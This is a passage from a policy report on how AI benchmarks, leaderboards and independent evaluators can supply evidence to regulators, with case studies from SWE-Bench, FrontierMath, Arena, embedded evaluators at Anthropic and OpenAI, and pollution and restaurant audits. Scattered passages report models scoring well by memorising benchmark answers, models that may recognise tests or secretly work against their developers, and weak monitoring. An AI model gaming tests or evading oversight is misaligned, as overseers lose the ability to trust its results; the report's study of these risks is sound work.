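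That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Models could score higher mainly by using details that should not have been available to them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Every leading model it checked could also reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions. A rising score therefore increasingly reflected what was in the training data.

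OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model therefore failed about 144 tasks, but an AI-assisted review identified 200 broken ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 of those. Some of the tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. A faulty test can make a model look better or worse than it is, and a regulator cannot assume that the errors cancel out.

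On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best reported score rose from about 6% to 97.6% in 14 months. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave the leading score in July 2025 as 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, or 18 problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

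Most of this increase came from better models, but the test had changed too. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a second edition, released in June 2026, which corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7. Astra's 97.6% is 40 of the 41 private problems in that edition. At most 31 of the original problems were sound, so if GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were all to sound problems, it had already solved about 60% of the sound ones. Comparing its 38% directly with Astra's 97.6% would therefore overstate how much the models had improved.

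With only one private problem left to solve, Tier 4 is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. A saturated test can still reveal a serious decline, though small declines are much harder to detect. If a model that had solved 40 of the 41 problems solved only 30 after an update, that would be good reason to investigate.

### How many questions it takes to detect a decline

If the insurer's chatbot fell from 90% correct to 88%, members who send 10,000 questions a month would get 200 more wrong answers. A regulator might want an 80% chance of detecting this fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It might also accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when nothing has changed, known as the 5% significance level. If each version of the chatbot answers a separate random sample, the number of questions needed per version is

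n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the old and new accuracy, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the two scores vary by chance. In this example, that part is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, so n = 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 questions.

| Fall in accuracy | Questions per version, separate samples |
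|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |

A specialist medical test of 200 questions could reliably detect a fall in accuracy only if it dropped to about 80%, which would mean 1,000 more wrong answers a month. If 1% of members' questions concern emergencies, a random sample of 3,800 contains about 38 emergency questions, far too few to detect a small increase in dangerous advice. The operator would need a separate and much larger set of emergency cases.

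Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate samples one version may happen to get more of the hard ones. With the same questions, only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. The number needed is then roughly

n = 7.84 × (share of questions whose result changes) / (fall in accuracy)²

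If 4% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, the result changes on 6% of questions and accuracy falls by 2 points. The regulator then needs about 1,200 questions instead of 3,800. If the result changes on 10% of questions and accuracy still falls by 2 points, the regulator needs about 2,000.

The same model can get different results on the same problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the original 48 Tier 4 problems, once through the ChatGPT website and once through its own software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems each time and eight in total, so it solved four of them in only one run. Chance or the different software therefore changed the result on 8% of the problems. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance, but costs more.

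Reusing questions also gives them another chance to leak with each run. The new version may then answer from memory, which would hide a real decline. A developer may learn which topics the test covers and protect performance on those while other topics get worse. Replacing part of the test each time, as with secret questions, limits both problems but makes each comparison somewhat less precise.

A regulator that monitors many products will also see false alarms. If it tested 100 unchanged chatbots every month at the 5% significance level, about five would show a significant difference by chance each time, and two or three of those differences would be declines. A second test with different questions would rule out most of these false declines.

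### What a usable record needs

A regulator can compare scores over time only if somebody has recorded what each one describes. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* proposes that every rank should have a note stating the exact system, test procedure, marking method and uncertainty. Readers need this information. In a forum post, *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user who could not reproduce Hugging Face's mathematics scores had to ask which testing software version and settings the company had used.

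| Part of the record | Purpose | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version identifiers | Match a score to the product on sale | The operator, as a condition of entry, or a regulator by law |
| Dated snapshots of old versions | Test old and new versions side by side | A large customer by contract, or a regulator by law |
| Notice of changes | Show when a new test is due | The insurer by contract with the developer, and the regulator by law |
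| Rerun rules | Ensure equal treatment after a correction | The regulator, by rejecting scores without them |
| Archived old scores | Preserve the evidence behind past decisions | The regulator, by rejecting scores without them |
| Common questions across editions | Separate a harder test from a worse product | The regulator, by rejecting scores without them |

Leaderboard operators control the last three parts, so a regulator that uses scores as evidence needs no new power over developers to obtain those parts. It can refuse scores from any leaderboard that does not provide them.

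Epoch AI already does much of this. It keeps the old edition of FrontierMath Tier 4 online with a dated list of changes, and its internal records link each result to the exact version of the testing code. In January 2026, it found faults affecting two problems. For one problem, the fault was in the grading software, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers. The other problem was flawed, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%.

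These rules suit a research site better than a regulator. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that when Epoch upgraded its version of the benchmark in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and that it retested key models and removed results from earlier versions from its default graph. A small company's chatbot might never be important enough to retest, and so would have no score comparable with its rivals'. An operator whose scores had legal effects would have to retest every regulated product or state plainly that the old and new scores cannot be compared. It would also have to keep records for products it no longer tests, unlike Arena, which stopped sampling many models without notice.

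With common questions and snapshots, the operator can explain the insurer's fall from 91% to 88%. Suppose the chatbot got 91% on the 400 unchanged questions in both March and June, but only 76% on the 100 new ones. The June average is 0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 76 = 88%. The new questions may be harder, or the chatbot may have got worse on topics that the old questions did not cover. To find out, the operator can give the new questions to the March version. If that version also scores 76%, the chatbot has probably not declined, but if it scores 91%, the regulator has reason to ask what changed.

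This check is possible only if someone has kept the March version working, including the insurer's instructions, documents and filters as well as the model. Developers have little commercial reason to keep retired models running, so a regulator might have to require it by law for a fixed period. The public would not need access. For example, a tester could use a preserved copy of the sycophantic GPT-4o to check whether a new test detects sycophancy, without anyone having to offer that model to customers again.

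Readers should be told when either the product or the test changes. In May 2026, a month before the corrected edition appeared, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI was less open about changes to the figures it published when it launched GPT-6 Astra. TNW reported that Fortune had compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed. One was the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On a test of 41 problems, those are 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to explain what changed when they revise a published score.

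If companies had to report every change to a product, minor updates would overwhelm the regulator, so the law would have to say which changes require notice or a new test. The FDA similarly lets makers of some medical devices agree certain changes with it in advance. New models, new standing instructions and new filters should probably count, since OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour overnight by changing its instructions.

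An identifier also depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer could keep the same name after changing the model, or send the tester a better version than its customers get. A leaderboard operator can look for this by buying access anonymously and comparing the replies, but small differences may be due to chance. To be sure, someone has to inspect the developer's deployment logs, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to share them without a legal order.

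## Who runs the evaluation and who pays

A regulator that relies on someone else's test has to trust the tester as well as the developer. Suppose an insurer hires a testing company to check its chatbot, and the tester expects to lose the contract if the chatbot fails. The tester could use good questions and the right version of the chatbot but still mark doubtful answers generously, and nobody could tell from the score.

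### Five parts of independence

An evaluator is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on the firm it tests or on the result. It also needs access that the firm cannot withdraw after a bad score, a free choice of tests, and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Neither the evaluator nor its staff should be hoping for a future contract, investment or job from the firm. Few evaluators meet all five requirements, and different kinds of organisation tend to miss different ones.

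| | Academic | Commercial | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Grants, some from AI companies | Fees, often from the developers tested | Donations, some from people with stakes in AI companies | Taxes |
| Access | Usually only the public product | By contract, often before release | By agreement with the developer | By agreement, or by law where one exists |
| Choice of tests | Free, within a small budget | Partly the customer's | Free within the agreed scope | Officials decide, under political direction |
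| Right to publish | Strong for public products | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Limited by secrecy rules |
| Later business | Industry jobs and grants | Repeat contracts | Continued access and industry jobs | Industry jobs |

Who owns an evaluator can matter more than what type of organisation it is. For example, Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards rank Meta's models, and Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 for about $14 billion.

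### Arena becomes a company

While Arena was a Berkeley research project, it ran on grants and donated computing, some of it from industry, including Google's Kaggle and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In April 2025 its founders announced that they were forming a company to pay for the site's growth, and promised that the leaderboard would never be biased for or against any provider. A month later the company raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, whose models Arena ranks.

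In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. Customers get a detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors judged their models, samples of the underlying votes and a guaranteed delivery date. In January 2026 the company announced that these sales were running at more than $30 million a year, and by the autumn the annual rate was $100 million.

No public evidence shows that Arena has changed a score to please a customer, and its published code and data would make crude favouritism risky. Its commercial interest matters more for decisions about the rules, such as whether to limit private testing. If ten laboratories supplied most of the $100 million, each would pay Arena up to $10 million a year, and Arena would have a financial reason to hesitate before adopting a rule that several of them disliked. Arena also sells advice on how a model performs with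 the voters who determine that model's public rank. A regulator using the leaderboard would want to know who the customers are and how much each pays.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit, but its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, led to a dispute over OpenAI's funding and access. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems on which no model had scored above 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions.

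Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI had told some contributors that a laboratory was providing money, but it had not done so systematically or named the laboratory. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that a held-out set would allow an independent check. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that this set was still in development. He believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test.

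Later that month Epoch AI published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to about 50. Epoch AI now states OpenAI's funding and access beside the scores, and for the harder Tier 4 it initially withheld the solutions to 20 of the 48 private problems. It also promised to be open with future contributors about who was paying and who would have access.

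In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, and it scored about 10%. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power and had tested on a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one announced in December. Given these differences, the result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model's true score is 25% on both the 50 held-out problems and 240 visible ones, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 points. The model would have to score at least 13 points higher on the visible problems before anyone could be reasonably confident that access had helped it.

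OpenAI's money was probably necessary, because expert mathematicians are expensive and few other funders were interested. The contract's secrecy did more damage than the funding, because it kept the people best placed to object from knowing about the arrangement. A regulator could reasonably accept a benchmark funded by a developer if the contract was public and the developer had no access to the questions used for official scores.

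### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Neither dispute shows whether the way evaluators are paid changes what they report. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose customers.

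The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
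- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors falsified some of them.

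Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Since these auditors knew how to measure smoke, the false reports under the old system came from its incentives.

The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how widely pollution varies between plants. This modest drop came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

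The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. It also took place under a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Honest audits might have reduced pollution less if nobody had been able to act on them.

### Applying the Gujarat system to AI

A regulator could copy most of this system. Companies like the insurer would pay a levy into a common fund, the regulator would randomly pick an evaluator from an approved list, and a second evaluator would repeat some of the tests. Retesting can deter cheating even if it is rare. If an evaluator inflated the scores of five products and the regulator had a random 20% of products retested, the chance of retesting at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

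Back-checking works well for benchmark scores, because a second evaluator can put the same questions to the same version of the chatbot. It is harder to apply to judgements such as whether a developer monitors its models adequately, because two honest experts may disagree and no measurement can settle the question. Random assignment needs a reasonably long list of evaluators, because a developer could stay on good terms with all of them if only four or five organisations qualified. Every evaluator on the list would also need security good enough to handle any developer's secrets.

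Central funding may be the most useful change for leaderboards. An operator that already tests every model by the same rules has less need for random assignment, but it still needs income. If that income came from a compulsory levy, a developer that disliked its rank could not reduce the operator's income by cancelling a contract.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause severe harm, was the first to start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help competitors or malicious users, so outsiders see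 the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had received company equipment and workspace.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements with four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
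|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and safety practices, with employee-like access for six staff | Its own conclusions, with no company veto but with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months with six staff | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Its findings, subject to redaction and possible delay |
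| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | One report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Selected findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research can publish what it hears from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

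Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail than most companies' contracts with evaluators do. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but cannot publish results about it. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publicly list the requests OpenAI declined.

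*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if the delay has no fixed limit, customers may keep using a dangerous product while its developer works on a repair.

Many safety researchers thought the programme offered far less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz shared the criticism but welcomed the choice of evaluators, because OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

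Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority of its own and close ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

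### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much difference access can make. Each covered a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

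The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The public evidence was not enough to determine how well Anthropic monitored its models. The reviewers saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that monitoring was weaker than an outside reader would have concluded.

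In November, after seeing much more internal data, METR published a second review, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A leaderboard could hardly have raised this question, because the answer depended on how much Anthropic's researchers were getting done with the models.

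The public could not check most of METR's reasons for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's judgement of it.

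### What leaderboards and embedded evaluators each observe

An ordinary leaderboard tests a model after release or shortly before it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and a dangerous model could do harm during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

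Outside evaluators could see more than most do now, even without working on site. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the paper proposes standard access levels that a regulator could name in its rules.

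Leaderboards can cover more companies than embedded evaluators can, because a leaderboard operator can also test models from developers that have never let an evaluator in. The operator can also keep testing after a six-week assessment has ended. Embedded evaluators sometimes cover several companies too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only because all four had agreed to take part.

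Neither method is very well suited to evaluating the insurer's chatbot. The embedded evaluators study the companies that make the underlying models, not the insurer. A leaderboard's operators could at least test the finished chatbot if they had a member's account.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a standard setting out the terms evaluators should insist on. Dave and colleagues note that it covers access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators also complete a checklist about matters such as shares and current employment, which they can publish with their results.

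In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard misses conflicts of interest that medical journals and scientific societies have covered for years. It covers whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet "No" was still the correct checklist entry for simultaneous employment. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

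The rule against control by the developer does not mention control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the investment if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the assessment. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

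Some of these gaps are easy to close by asking about the previous four years, job offers and competitors' investments. The hope of future access is harder to address, because no form can show whether an evaluator softened a sentence to be invited back. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* thought the fear of losing access was a better criticism than the fact that staff move between companies and evaluators, since few people have the necessary expertise. Only an access right that the developer cannot revoke would remove that fear.

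The standard has some value as it is. Anyone can learn about the job talks because METR disclosed them, although the checklist did not require it to. Readers who think the talks matter can give the assessment less weight.

### Why access is not evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. A Brookings article from September 2026 makes this point in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Cotra (2026) makes the argument most fully in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

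An evaluator inside an AI company often has to form an overall impression from incomplete evidence, whereas a financial auditor can compare accounts with a detailed set of rules. If it publishes only that impression, other researchers cannot find the evaluator's mistakes or turn its reasoning into a standard. In METR's November assessment, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

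Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each one and publishes the result. In its work at OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Readers can then see exactly what the evaluator checked, but the developer might choose claims that are easy to defend.

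Public leaderboards do better on this point because outsiders can check much of their evidence, even if it is shallow. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A regulator could ask embedded evaluators to turn what they learn into repeatable tests where they can do so without exposing secrets.

### Reputation and political pressure

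Defenders of paid evaluators reply that an evaluator caught flattering its customers would soon lose the credibility they pay for. This argument is serious in Arena's case, because developers care about their rank only while the public trusts the rankings. It was much weaker in Gujarat, where the plants paying for audits wanted lenient ones, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

Reputation can also fail when the fees are large and the mistakes take years to surface. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting. The scandal that followed destroyed Andersen, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money. The United States then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would stop a leaderboard operator from selling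 a developer advice on improving its models while also producing the developer's official score.

Public funding removes the commercial pressure but can bring political pressure. In March 2025, WIRED reported that the US standards agency NIST had removed AI safety and fairness from the aims in its agreement with outside researchers and added reducing "ideological bias". Three months later, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government that wants its own country's companies to win could also discourage unflattering results about them. Elected officials are entitled to set priorities, but an evaluator whose tests change with each administration cannot produce a consistent record.

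Compulsory industry funding is a possible middle way. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model. These began as associations that steam-boiler owners founded in the nineteenth century, after a series of explosions, to inspect one another's boilers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by compulsory fees from the firms it regulates. If a law fixed the levy for several years at a time and an independent board chose the tests, neither a developer nor a new minister could quickly cut off the evaluator's money. The board's members would still need protection from dismissal, and Parliament or Congress could change the law.

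## What publishing scores achieves without enforcement

Secure funding lets an evaluator publish unwelcome scores, but somebody still has to act on them. Disclosure regulation leaves this to customers. The law requires a firm to publish facts about its product, such as the calories in a meal, but doesn't set a minimum standard for quality. An AI leaderboard also relies on customers, but usually no law requires developers to take part or show their scores to buyers.

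Restaurants, hospitals and nursing homes offer evidence on whether publishing scores works. Authorities already inspected or licensed them when public grades were introduced, so researchers could look for what publication added. The Gujarat audits can't show whether publication works without enforcement, because the regulator there could close a factory.

### From a published score to a safer product

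*Transition from hospital to nursing home* explains the theory behind public reporting, which researchers call the "selection pathway" in *Transition from hospital to nursing home*. Customers choose the better providers, and the loss of business pushes the others to improve. Five things have to happen:

1. Buyers see the score before they choose.
2. They understand what it measures.
3. They can switch to another product.
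4. Enough of them do switch.
5. Firms respond by improving the product and not merely the score.

The share of members who might respond shrinks at each step. Suppose 40% of the insurer's members see a poor safety score for its chatbot, half of those understand it, half of those could change insurer, and a fifth of those do. The insurer loses 2% of its members, which may cost it less than repairing the chatbot.

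Members of the public can do little with leaderboard scores for most AI products. With an insurer's chatbot, for example, the insurer chose the model, and an employer may have chosen the insurer. Even interested readers can misjudge a score, as the volunteers who tried the Systemic Risk Index did. The insurer is much better placed because it can read several leaderboards, run its own trials and often switch to another developer's model without rebuilding the whole chatbot. Leaderboards therefore probably have the most influence on business customers, who will also care about price and speed.

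Customer choice also does little to protect people who aren't customers. A diner who picks a dirty restaurant risks their own health, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack had no say in which model the attacker used. The attacker may even use a safety ranking to find the model most likely to comply with harmful requests.

Where buyers see a score matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp, a review site. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to receive a second one. An AI safety score on a specialist website is like a hygiene score in a county database. A label inside the insurer's chatbot would reach many more of the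 chatbot's users.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score. Cities within the county could require restaurants to display the results or let them choose.

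*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors arrived at random times, and cities made hygiene grade cards compulsory on different dates, which allowed a comparison of restaurants with and without cards in the same period. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, nearly $15,000 a year on average, and by 0.7% at B-grade ones, and lowered it by 1% at C-grade ones. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%.

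Scores rose almost as much, by 3.9%, where display was optional. Economic theory predicts this. Suppose three chatbots deserve safety scores of 90, 70 and 50, and buyers who can't tell them apart treat each as a 70. The best developer publishes its 90. Buyers then expect the other two to average 60, so the developer with 70 publishes as well, and buyers can infer the third's low score from its silence. The theory assumes that developers can prove their scores cheaply and that buyers notice when a score is missing. The Los Angeles results support it only weakly, because restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. Where display was optional, restaurants with a B or C also did not do significantly worse than those with an A, perhaps because diners didn't realise that a missing card could hide a bad grade.

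Higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the 20% finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

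Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% result but found another explanation. A large salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California before the grades began, and illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. Between 1994 and 1999, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

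The researchers then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found nearly the same "effect". The original model also treated food-related and other digestive illnesses as following the same trend outside Los Angeles, although the two were moving in opposite directions. When the researchers corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. The margin of error included a fall in admissions of about 18%, so the reanalysis removes the evidence for a large benefit but does not prove that there was none.

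Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found a pronounced decline relative to central and northern California but an insignificant one relative to southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The outbreak seems the better explanation, because the decline began years before grading was introduced.

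Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue and inspection results, so there is still good reason to think that diners responded to the cards. It is less clear that kitchens became cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

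Besides leaving diners to act on the scores, Los Angeles County closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation. Leslie also warned against applying the result to every industry. In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, he gave the example of health insurers. Their customers disagree about what they want, and the insurers might adjust their behaviour to the grading criteria even if the criteria were poor.

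### Report cards for heart surgery

Surgeons did something like this when states began publishing their patients' death rates. New York published death rates after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital from December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns more than the state's data show, so the surgeon can improve a published rate by turning away patients who are riskier than their records suggest.

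Suppose a hospital sees 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 20% die with surgery and 40% without it. If it operates on everyone, it can expect 3.8 deaths. If it refuses the very ill patients, its surgical death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, but expected deaths rise to 5.8. A perfect adjustment for risk would remove the temptation to refuse them, but the state would need to know everything the surgeon knew.

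Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. They included patients who never had surgery, because report cards could change whom surgeons operated on but could hardly affect who had a heart attack. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

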